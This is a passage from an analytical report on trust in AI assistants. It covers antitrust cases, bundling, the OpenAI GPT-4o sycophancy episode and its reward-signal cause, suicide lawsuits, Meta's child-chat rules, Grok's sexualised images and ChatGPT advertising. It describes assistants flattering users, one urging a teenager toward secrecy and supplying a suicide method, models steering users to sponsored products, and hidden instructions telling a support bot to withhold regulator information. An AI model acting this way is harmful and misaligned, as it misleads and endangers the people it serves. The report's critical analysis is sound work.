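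Meta's best argument is that people can reach AI assistants in other ways. In *Meta criticises EU antitrust move against WhatsApp block on AI rivals* (Foo, 2026), a spokesperson lists app stores, operating systems, devices and websites. The argument clearly holds for ChatGPT, which does not need WhatsApp to find users. It is less convincing for an unknown start-up, and the Commission's case is largely about small companies and newcomers.

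The Commission published the full text of the June decision on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

The argument that rival assistants have other routes to users may carry more weight in the final decision. The law firm Steptoe explains that a dominant company that refuses access from the start generally breaks the law only if competitors cannot do without that access. The Commission can meet the test more easily when a company withdraws access it has already given, as Meta did. But Steptoe expects the final decision to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants or just attractive, and whether withdrawing access eliminates effective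 competition.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm representing Meta. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) describes the appeal as a test of a power the Commission rarely uses. The Commission had used it only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Steptoe thinks Meta may dispute that the matter was urgent or the damage irreparable. Meta has an encouraging precedent from 2001, when the court suspended a similar order against the data company IMS Health within months. The Commission later withdrew that order.

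Free access was still in place in mid-October, despite the appeal. Meta's updated pricing policy listed replies as free in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Türkiye, while Meta charged for them in Brazil. The ban remained everywhere else, because Meta permits rival assistants only where the law requires it. On 4 December 2026, Meta gave the Paris start-up Twin 30 days to stop running its assistant on WhatsApp outside those places (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Gives French AI Assistant Twin 30 Days to Leave WhatsApp*). Users in Spain can choose their assistant on WhatsApp because a regulator required Meta to allow it, and they can count on that choice while the order lasts, whatever they think of Meta's motives.

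The EU order restores a choice between assistants, but it doesn't let anyone remove Meta AI, so people who want no assistant are in the same position as in March 2025. The Italian case comes closer to addressing their complaint. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* discusses measures that would also stop Meta from changing WhatsApp in ways that "amplify the presence of Meta AI" at competitors' expense. These measures would mainly protect competitors and only incidentally help people who want a plain messaging app.

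### When leaving costs too much

Customers who lose trust in a company can usually punish it by leaving. Building an assistant into another product makes this harder. Let *w* be the value a person gets from WhatsApp's messaging and *a* the value of having the assistant there, which is negative for someone who would rather not have it. If the assistant were a separate app, the person would delete it as soon as *a* fell below zero. Since it comes with WhatsApp, leaving makes sense only when

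*w* + *a* < 0

If messaging is worth €20 a month to someone, the assistant can do that person almost €20 worth of harm a month before they would be better off leaving. That value, *w*, is very large for many people because their friends, school groups and employers are all on WhatsApp. In Brazil, 99% of smartphone owners have it installed, according to PPC Land. A person who leaves can't take all those contacts along, so Meta could make the assistant considerably worse without losing many users.

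People can still ignore the assistant, which punishes Meta if enough of them do. But ignoring it doesn't help someone whose friends keep consulting it in a group chat. It also means doing without an assistant in WhatsApp, unless a rival is available there. Allowing rivals into WhatsApp therefore matters for trust as well as competition, because users can then switch from Meta AI to another assistant without leaving the app their friends use.

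People who decide to leave WhatsApp may need the company's help to do it. In October 2026, the privacy-software company Redact found hidden notes in WhatsApp's help pages, which only an AI system would read. Saltman (2026) reports in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that one note told the AI not to recommend a data protection regulator to people who could not delete their accounts. Another told it not to cite the relevant law once a user had mentioned a lawyer. WhatsApp said the notes were instructions for its customer-support chatbot and had appeared on the pages because of a bug, which it fixed. Redact has a commercial interest in such findings, but WhatsApp's reply confirms what the notes were for. There may be sensible reasons to keep a chatbot from giving legal advice, but WhatsApp's own European privacy policy tells users that they can complain to a regulator,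 and people who cannot delete their accounts are the ones who most need to know that.

With a paid product, a company can also make people pay for an assistant they did not ask for. Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel, and raised the price. In Australia, the Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year. In October 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million subscribers. According to the regulator, Microsoft told subscribers they could accept the new price or cancel, without mentioning a "Classic" plan that had no Copilot and cost the old price. Subscribers could find that plan only by starting to cancel. In November, Microsoft apologised for not being clearer and offered refunds to people who switched to the Classic plan.

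The hidden plan illustrates why revenue from a bundle is poor evidence of trust. Some subscribers presumably wanted Copilot, and others paid because they needed Word and thought they had no alternative. Microsoft could have told the two groups apart by showing all three options on one page.

### Two companies behind one assistant

Meta and Microsoft put assistants under their own names into their own products. Users know Siri as Apple's, but Apple is not the only company responsible for the model behind it. In January 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next generation of models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and on Private Cloud Compute, its own system for requests too demanding for a phone. The companies did not disclose a price in the announcement, but Bloomberg had reported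 in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

Google trains the Gemini models, while Apple adapts them and decides what Siri may do and which user data it can use. Apple is therefore the deployer and does part of a developer's work. If Siri gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine, the cause could be Google's training, Apple's changes or the information Apple passed to the model. The user can't tell which, and Google may not be able to either, because the request ran on Apple's systems. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that its own staff can't read people's requests, which protects privacy but leaves the same gap in the evidence as Incognito Chat.

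Giving the user a claim against Apple seems fairest. Apple chose the model, put its own name on the assistant and can withdraw it. It can also negotiate with Google over who tests for which faults and who pays when something goes wrong, which an iPhone owner can't do. Apple may be unable to repair a fault in Gemini itself, but the prospect of paying for it would give Apple a reason to test thoroughly and to demand information from Google. This rule would work less well for a small deployer, such as a local bank whose assistant is built on someone else's model. The bank has little bargaining power and may lack the skill to find such faults, so the developer would need duties of its own.

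Trust in Apple also covers only part of what Siri's users depend on. Someone who has studied Apple's privacy protections may know a lot about where a request goes but nothing about how Google trained and tested the model. To judge Siri's answers about health, they would need evidence from both companies about the version of the model that Siri uses.

The deal also gives people less choice. Google builds Gemini into Android, the system that runs most phones not made by Apple, so someone who switches from Android to an iPhone to avoid Google's AI may still get answers from a model based on Gemini. In Europe, someone who switches may not get the new Siri for now. Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* reports that in June 2026 Apple said the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts special duties on very large platforms, had forced it to postpone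 the launch there. It also reports that the European Commission rejected this accusation.

The Commission has used the same law to make it easier to replace Gemini on Android. It found that rival assistants had restricted access to important phone functions, and in July 2026 it ordered Google to give them equal access. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* notes that Google has until 1 August 2027 to carry out most of the measures. Until Google does so, Android users who lose trust in Gemini can install another assistant, but it may be able to do less on their phones.

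## What have failures shown about how companies decide?

Outsiders rarely see how an AI company makes decisions. They get a new version of the assistant without learning who objected to it or what the tests found. A serious failure can reveal more, because the company may publish an explanation, employees may talk to reporters, and courts can demand documents. The useful questions about each failure are what the company knew and when, what it did, and who found the problem first. A company that finds its own faults and acts on them is safer to rely on than one that learns about them from news reports.

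### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. A sycophantic assistant tends to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their good. For example, ChatGPT told a user who had jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal that the plan "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. More worryingly, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI acknowledged.

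OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the training went wrong. In one stage of training, the model answers prompts, and OpenAI rates the answers with several "reward signals" for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. Training then makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

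A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let *w* be the weight on user ratings and 1 − *w* the weight on the main signal. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The combined scores are

frank: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

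Flattery scores higher than the frank answer once *w* exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. If *w* starts at 0.3 and one change raises it to 0.4, the frank answer still scores higher, so someone who tests only that change sees no problem. A second change of the same size raises *w* to 0.5, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI suspects that its changes combined in a similar way, because each had looked beneficial individually.

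### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as maths, coding and general chat, and the results were mostly good. None of the tests used in the release decision measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher had identified the risk in 2021 and that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI therefore knew about the danger and could have built a test for it, but had not made one part of its release process.

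The safety tests that could block a release also focused mostly on harm done by malicious users, though they did cover how the model answered questions about suicide and health. A flattering assistant harms people who use it in good faith, often over many ordinary conversations, and OpenAI did not treat that kind of behaviour as a reason to stop a launch.

OpenAI then gave several candidate versions to small groups of users and compared their reactions, a method called A/B testing. A version known internally as HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. This was weak evidence that HH was good for them, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested whether users approved. A model that had learned to flatter would probably do well on that test. A better test would have measured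 something the thumbs-up button doesn't reward, such as whether the model corrects a user who is confidently wrong.

The problem showed up only in OpenAI's least formal check, the "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and gave too much praise. OpenAI gave more weight to HH's good numbers than to these experts' concerns.

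### The rollback and OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on X that the update improved "both intelligence and personality". Users began complaining right away. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. There is little to fault in OpenAI's speed once the complaints came in.

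OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to refine its training, but it did not mention the testers' doubts. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, called this post "relatively thin". He was delighted with OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, which he compared in *2nd May 2025* to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service breaks down. OpenAI disclosed in this second account that expert testers had been uneasy, that it had launched anyway and that this was "the wrong call". It also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future launches, even when the numbers looked good.

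OpenAI deserves credit for the second account, because without it, outsiders might have blamed the whole episode on a technical mishap. But reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries suggests the account was selective.

The most important omission from OpenAI's 2 May account is that its chief executive considered the restored version, known internally as GG, too flattering. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI described GG's behaviour as more balanced, which was true in comparison with HH. Hundreds of millions of people were returned to GG because OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose its gains in maths, science and coding.

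OpenAI also wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements could be true if the testers talked about sycophancy among themselves but made no formal objection, and OpenAI did acknowledge earlier discussions of the risk. Still, OpenAI's account suggests the testers had only a vague feeling, while the employees remember a specific complaint. OpenAI wrote only of "positive signals" from the users who tried HH and did not mention that it had brought more users back each day, a measure that also matters for revenue.

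### Warnings before the update

OpenAI had been receiving warnings for years. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, later told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their companions. Krueger tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued over whether this was too risky or adults should be free to choose, and OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways.

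In 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how ChatGPT affected users emotionally. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The new, more human-sounding voice made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove heavy use caused the problems, since lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more. Either way, the finding gave OpenAI a reason to look closely at its heaviest users.

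In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Altman and other leaders learned of ChatGPT's new behaviour in March, when users began emailing about incredible conversations in which it seemed to understand them as no person ever had. The Times has since found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died.

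Users discovered the problem first, and OpenAI learned of it because some of them wrote in. People in the middle of a delusion are unlikely to report an assistant for agreeing with them, so a company that waits for complaints will miss many of the worst cases.

### How a fraction of a percent becomes a million people

By October 2025, OpenAI had started measuring the problem. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three groups of users. The numbers of people below are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, roughly the total at the time.

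| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

The first row, for example, is

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

OpenAI's post gave only percentages, but others converted them into numbers of people, including the Australian Psychological Society in *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and just under 3 million, if they don't overlap at all. If the rates had stayed the same until September 2026, when OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, the figure in the first row would have been 1.8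 million.

OpenAI warned that such rare events are difficult to measure. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 out of a million users show a certain sign. A detector correctly flags 800 of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or about 700 people. It has flagged about 1,500 users, or 0.15%, although the true share is 0.1%, and almost half of the flagged users are false alarms. OpenAI's real estimates could be too high or too low.

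These figures also count people who may be in distress, whether or not ChatGPT has harmed them. Any group of 800 million includes many people who are thinking about suicide, and some of them may have found help because ChatGPT suggested it. But someone can be vulnerable without showing any sign of it in a given week. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

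To estimate harm, outsiders would need to know how often ChatGPT answers these people badly. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5, the model that had replaced GPT-4o as the default, gave 65% fewer undesirable responses in conversations about self-harm and suicide, but it did not publish the original rate. A 65% reduction would leave 42,000 of the 1.2 million people getting a bad response each week if one in ten had been getting one before, or 420 if the earlier figure was one in a thousand.

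In OpenAI's tests on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the version released in August. Clinicians also found that the update gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. This looks like progress, and Stanford psychiatrists who tested GPT-5 separately also found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But the August version was supposed to be the safer replacement for GPT-4o, and it failed nearly three-quarters of the difficult cases once OpenAI had a test for them.

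### Raine v. OpenAI and the other private suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the HH update. He had been using ChatGPT for schoolwork since 2024 and began talking with it about suicide in March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family and, in its last messages, gave him instructions for a method.

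His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. They allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they can prove this, it would be important evidence about OpenAI's priorities. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

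OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its court reply, it argued that he had shown significant risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also blamed his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the chatbot (LexisNexis, *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen’s death*).

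The figure of 100 supports OpenAI because it shows that the safeguards often worked. It contradicts *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), a policy paper that states as fact that ChatGPT did not encourage Raine to seek professional help. But the figure also hurts OpenAI, because if the model detected the danger more than 100 times, detection was not the main problem. OpenAI had to decide what should happen after the tenth or the fiftieth warning, and its system apparently let the conversation continue. This doesn't mean that any employee knew about Raine, since a model can react to signs of danger in a conversation that no one at the company reads.

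On 30 January 2026, a California judge ordered that 13 suits over deaths and mental health problems, including Raine's, be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines, explains in its *Case Update* that one San Francisco court will handle the shared pretrial questions, including whether GPT-4o was a defective product. These cases are still at an early stage. By early August, the judge had appointed the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In April, a federal judge allowed a separate suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself to go ahead, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be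 halted* (2026).

### The states sue

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that OpenAI and Altman knowingly marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Uthmeier then asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

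Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately in their own courts, but that the suits share lawyers and long passages of text. The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also cite its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI meant to manipulate users and make them dependent.

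The states' claim about intent is harder to prove than their claim about harm. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI overruled testers and put too much weight on users' approval. But it withdrew the update within days, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had wanted the most flattering model possible. There is stronger evidence that OpenAI had been warned. Under the consumer protection laws the states rely on, the outcome may depend largely on what the company told the public about safety while it was receiving those warnings.

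OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry instead of one company, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards, in August 2026, almost four years after it launched ChatGPT.

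At least eleven states have now sued OpenAI. Texas sued the company and Altman on 23 October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, and California followed in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). But eight suits that share lawyers and text are little more evidence than one, because they are not independent findings. The suits could produce much better evidence if courts make OpenAI hand over internal messages about the launches.

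### Meta's rules on conversations with children

The harmful behaviour in the GPT-4o case was an accident of training, but at Meta, staff had written rules that permitted harmful behaviour. In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. It allowed them to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

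Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesperson called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. That explanation is hard to accept, because the document was the policy that staff and contractors were supposed to apply. Better tests based on the document wouldn't have helped, since a chatbot that behaved as the passages allowed would have passed them.

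Meta knew what its rules allowed before any outsider did, and it changed them only after a reporter called. A US senator opened an investigation within a day of the reporter's story, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies later that month. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers.

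### Grok's images on X

Grok is the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X at the time. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly, so people could see what it was doing without a leaked document. Some of the photographs were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

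xAI had already had a warning. In August 2025, The Verge had reported that the company's video generator produced topless clips of the singer Taylor Swift. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, whose website search dates from just before the images spread, found that xAI's published plans for managing risk focused on severe, large-scale harms and gave little detail on how it protected individuals. The Grok images fell into that gap, and the people harmed were mostly not even users of the assistant.

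On 9 January 2026, X limited the feature in public replies to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office said this was insulting to victims because it turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. Less than a week later, X announced that it would block Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, had opened a formal investigation. California's attorney general and the European Commission also opened investigations that month.

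OpenAI took about three days to start withdrawing a model that flattered users, while xAI took more than two weeks to restrict a feature that was visibly producing illegal images. The comparison reflects badly on xAI, but a company whose failures happen in private may look better than it is. Outsiders could count the Grok images far more easily than ChatGPT's private conversations, which is part of the reason regulators on several continents could act within weeks.

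### What hindsight distorts

Outsiders don't know how often OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine, which makes the decision to overrule them hard to judge, even if it seems obviously wrong in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. If the testers had doubts about all five, their doubts about HH carried little information, but if they had never objected before, overruling them was reckless. OpenAI has not published their record, and successful launches don't lead to investigations that might reveal it.

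A decision can still be judged on what was known at the time. Let *p* be the probability that the testers are right, *H* the harm if the company launches a bad model, and *C* the cost of delaying long enough to find out. Delay makes sense when

*pH* > *C*

Even if the testers were right only one time in five, a delay would have been worthwhile if the harm was more than five times as bad as waiting. Waiting would have meant that ChatGPT kept its existing model for perhaps a few more weeks while staff tested for sycophancy, and the harm could have reached 500 million weekly users. By that reasoning, launching was a mistake even before anyone had complained, and hindsight was needed only to know exactly what went wrong.

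Counting failures can also mislead. Suppose two assistants each contribute to one serious crisis a year per million users. The one with 800 million users will have 800 cases, while the one with 20 million will have 20, which may never be reported in the press. OpenAI has faced more lawsuits than most of its rivals, but it also has more users and has published more about those users' mental health, which gives critics more to quote. If people treat a company as the most dangerous because it publishes its figures, its competitors have a good reason not to publish theirs.

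Later explanations have a related weakness, because the people who write them know the outcome and have a reputation to protect. A record written before launch would be more useful. It could list the test results, the objections and the reason for going ahead, and the company could give it to an outside body on the day of release. Investigators could then compare it with what happened, without relying on the company's later account or employees' memories. Such records would also preserve cases where testers objected and were wrong.

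## Where do a company's interests conflict with its users'?

The holiday example from Manzini and colleagues, with prices added here, shows how such a conflict works. A user asks an assistant to book a hotel. Two hotels suit the user equally well, but one costs €100 a night and the other €120, and the more expensive one pays the developer €10 a night for the booking. The developer then earns more when the user spends more. It can steer the user to the €120 hotel without saying anything false, because that hotel is pleasant and has a room.

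No large developer openly sells recommendations this way. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared companies' official policies as of May and found no documented case of an assistant auctioning space inside the text of its answers. But companies now earn money from conversations in other ways.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month according to Fortune (2026). Under the rules in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, are labelled as sponsored and are kept visually separate. Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks, but no chats. During the test, OpenAI kept ads away from users it believed were under 18 and from sensitive topics such as health and politics. The more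 expensive plans have no ads, and free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses ads separately from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. Software turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, then uses them to find ads that might match. A language model then interprets the chat and selects candidate ads. Filters remove those that break OpenAI's rules or don't fit an advertiser's budget, and an auction sets the placement and price.

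The separation is a useful safeguard, because the answering model doesn't need information about who is bidding. But the same company runs both systems, and its managers decide what to train the answering model for. They can also see which conversations attract valuable ads. For example, a long comparison of twelve mattresses leaves more room for ads than telling the user that their old mattress is probably fine.

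OpenAI's ad business has grown fast. By 31 August, ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, they had reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). With over a billion weekly users, $1 billion a year is still less than a dollar per user, compared with $96 from a Go subscriber. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to sell more ads.

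OpenAI has already loosened some of its early limits on advertising in ChatGPT. US advertisers can now reach people who haven't logged in, as Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reports, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that two outside advertising firms would help fill empty slots. None of these changes breaks OpenAI's promise about answers.

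Outsiders have checked part of that promise. Emma Lurie and three colleagues set up 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the ads were clearly separate from the answers. Accounts with lower incomes were also more likely to see them. Each extra $1,000 of household income multiplied the odds by 0.98, so a difference of $50,000 would multiply them by

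0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The researchers could not tell why, and they did not conclude that OpenAI targets poorer people.

The audit confirms that users can tell the ads from the answers, but an answer can favour an advertiser without looking like an ad. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that users cannot find out whether OpenAI has tweaked responses to favour a product. OpenAI reported in March that ads had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures, and users who don't notice that answers favour advertisers would go on trusting ChatGPT anyway.

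A better test would record which hotels ChatGPT recommends before and after a chain starts advertising, and compare the change with any change for chains that don't advertise. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would not be enough, because a bias from training could affect both. OpenAI could make the test much easier by publishing a dated list of its advertisers.

### Anthropic's refusal and the case for ads

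Anthropic has ruled out ads for now. Its *Claude is a space to think* promises no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers, and no product placements that users did not ask for. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can explore causes such as stress or habits, but if the assistant carries ads, its maker also has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic adds that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets.

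The argument is sound, though it also suits Anthropic's business, which depends on company contracts and subscriptions. Anyone can check whether ads appear in Claude, but Anthropic says it may revisit the policy and promises only to be open about its reasons. It also wants Claude to handle purchases from start to finish. If shops paid a commission on those purchases, the conflict in the hotel example would return even without ads. Anthropic's principle that the user must initiate any dealings with other companies would not solve this, because the user in that example also initiated the booking.

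OpenAI defends ads mainly by saying that they pay for free access. This is a serious argument, because large models are expensive to run and many people cannot afford a subscription. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of such platforms, supports part of it. In the model, a cap on advertising makes the free version more pleasant but gives the company less reason to improve it, so a strict cap does not always help users.

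In the same model, ads can hurt subscribers who never see them. Suppose a user values a paid plan at $25 a month and a free plan without ads at $12. The company can charge at most $13 for the paid plan. If ads reduce the value of the free plan to $8, the company can charge $17, and the subscriber pays $4 more for the same assistant.

### Does hidden influence work?

Developers could build the assistant in the hotel example today. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models behave when a sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's. A re-examination of that work, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), reports that most of the 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator's instructions nudged them to.

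The follow-up study also found that a short request for a table cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero across two OpenAI models. This probably works because a table puts the prices side by side. But it only helps people who think to ask, and it may not work against a preference that a developer has trained into the model rather than written into its instructions. Neither study shows that any company steers its users like this.

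If hidden steering changes what people do, it probably works best on choices where they have no view of their own. Someone who asks for a hotel in an unfamiliar city wants the assistant to supply an opinion, while someone with settled views on taxes is more likely to notice a slanted answer and resist it.

Labelling sponsored recommendations may give users only limited protection. *Monetizing Intelligence* warns that disclosure may not solve the problem, because users can fail to recognise these recommendations within a chatbot's answers. A label tells users who notice it that someone is trying to persuade them, but they may still be persuaded.

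### Time against wellbeing

Anthropic also objects that ads reward a company for keeping people in the conversation, even if they never affect what an assistant recommends. Suppose a message costs the company 0.2 cents to answer and an ad earns it 2 cents. If one answer in twenty carries an ad, the average message brings in 0.1 cents, and the company loses money by prolonging the chat. If one in five does, the average rises to 0.4 cents, and longer chats become profitable. A company may therefore have no incentive to prolong chats when it introduces ads, but gain one as it shows more of them.

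Replacing ads with a flat subscription weakens the conflict between a company's interests and its users' but doesn't end it. Extra messages only add to the company's costs, but it still wants users to renew, and someone who has become dependent on an assistant is likely to do so.

A short conversation may be good for the user. Someone who can't sleep at 2 a.m., for example, may need one suggestion and then a reason to put the phone away. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, warns that an assistant optimised for engagement may agree with a judgment it should question, and over time may shift what users want towards things it can easily provide. Each reply can look helpful, so the user has little chance of noticing.

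Conflicts can also arise without advertising. ChatGPT had no ads in April 2025, when OpenAI released its sycophantic update. Lange argues that whether a conflict exists depends on the measure a company trains on. Measures of real benefit to users create no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect substitute, and relying on them is at first only a mistake. It becomes disloyal when the company knows about the flaw and leaves it because fixing it would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a conflict from the start.

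### What a conversation is worth to the company

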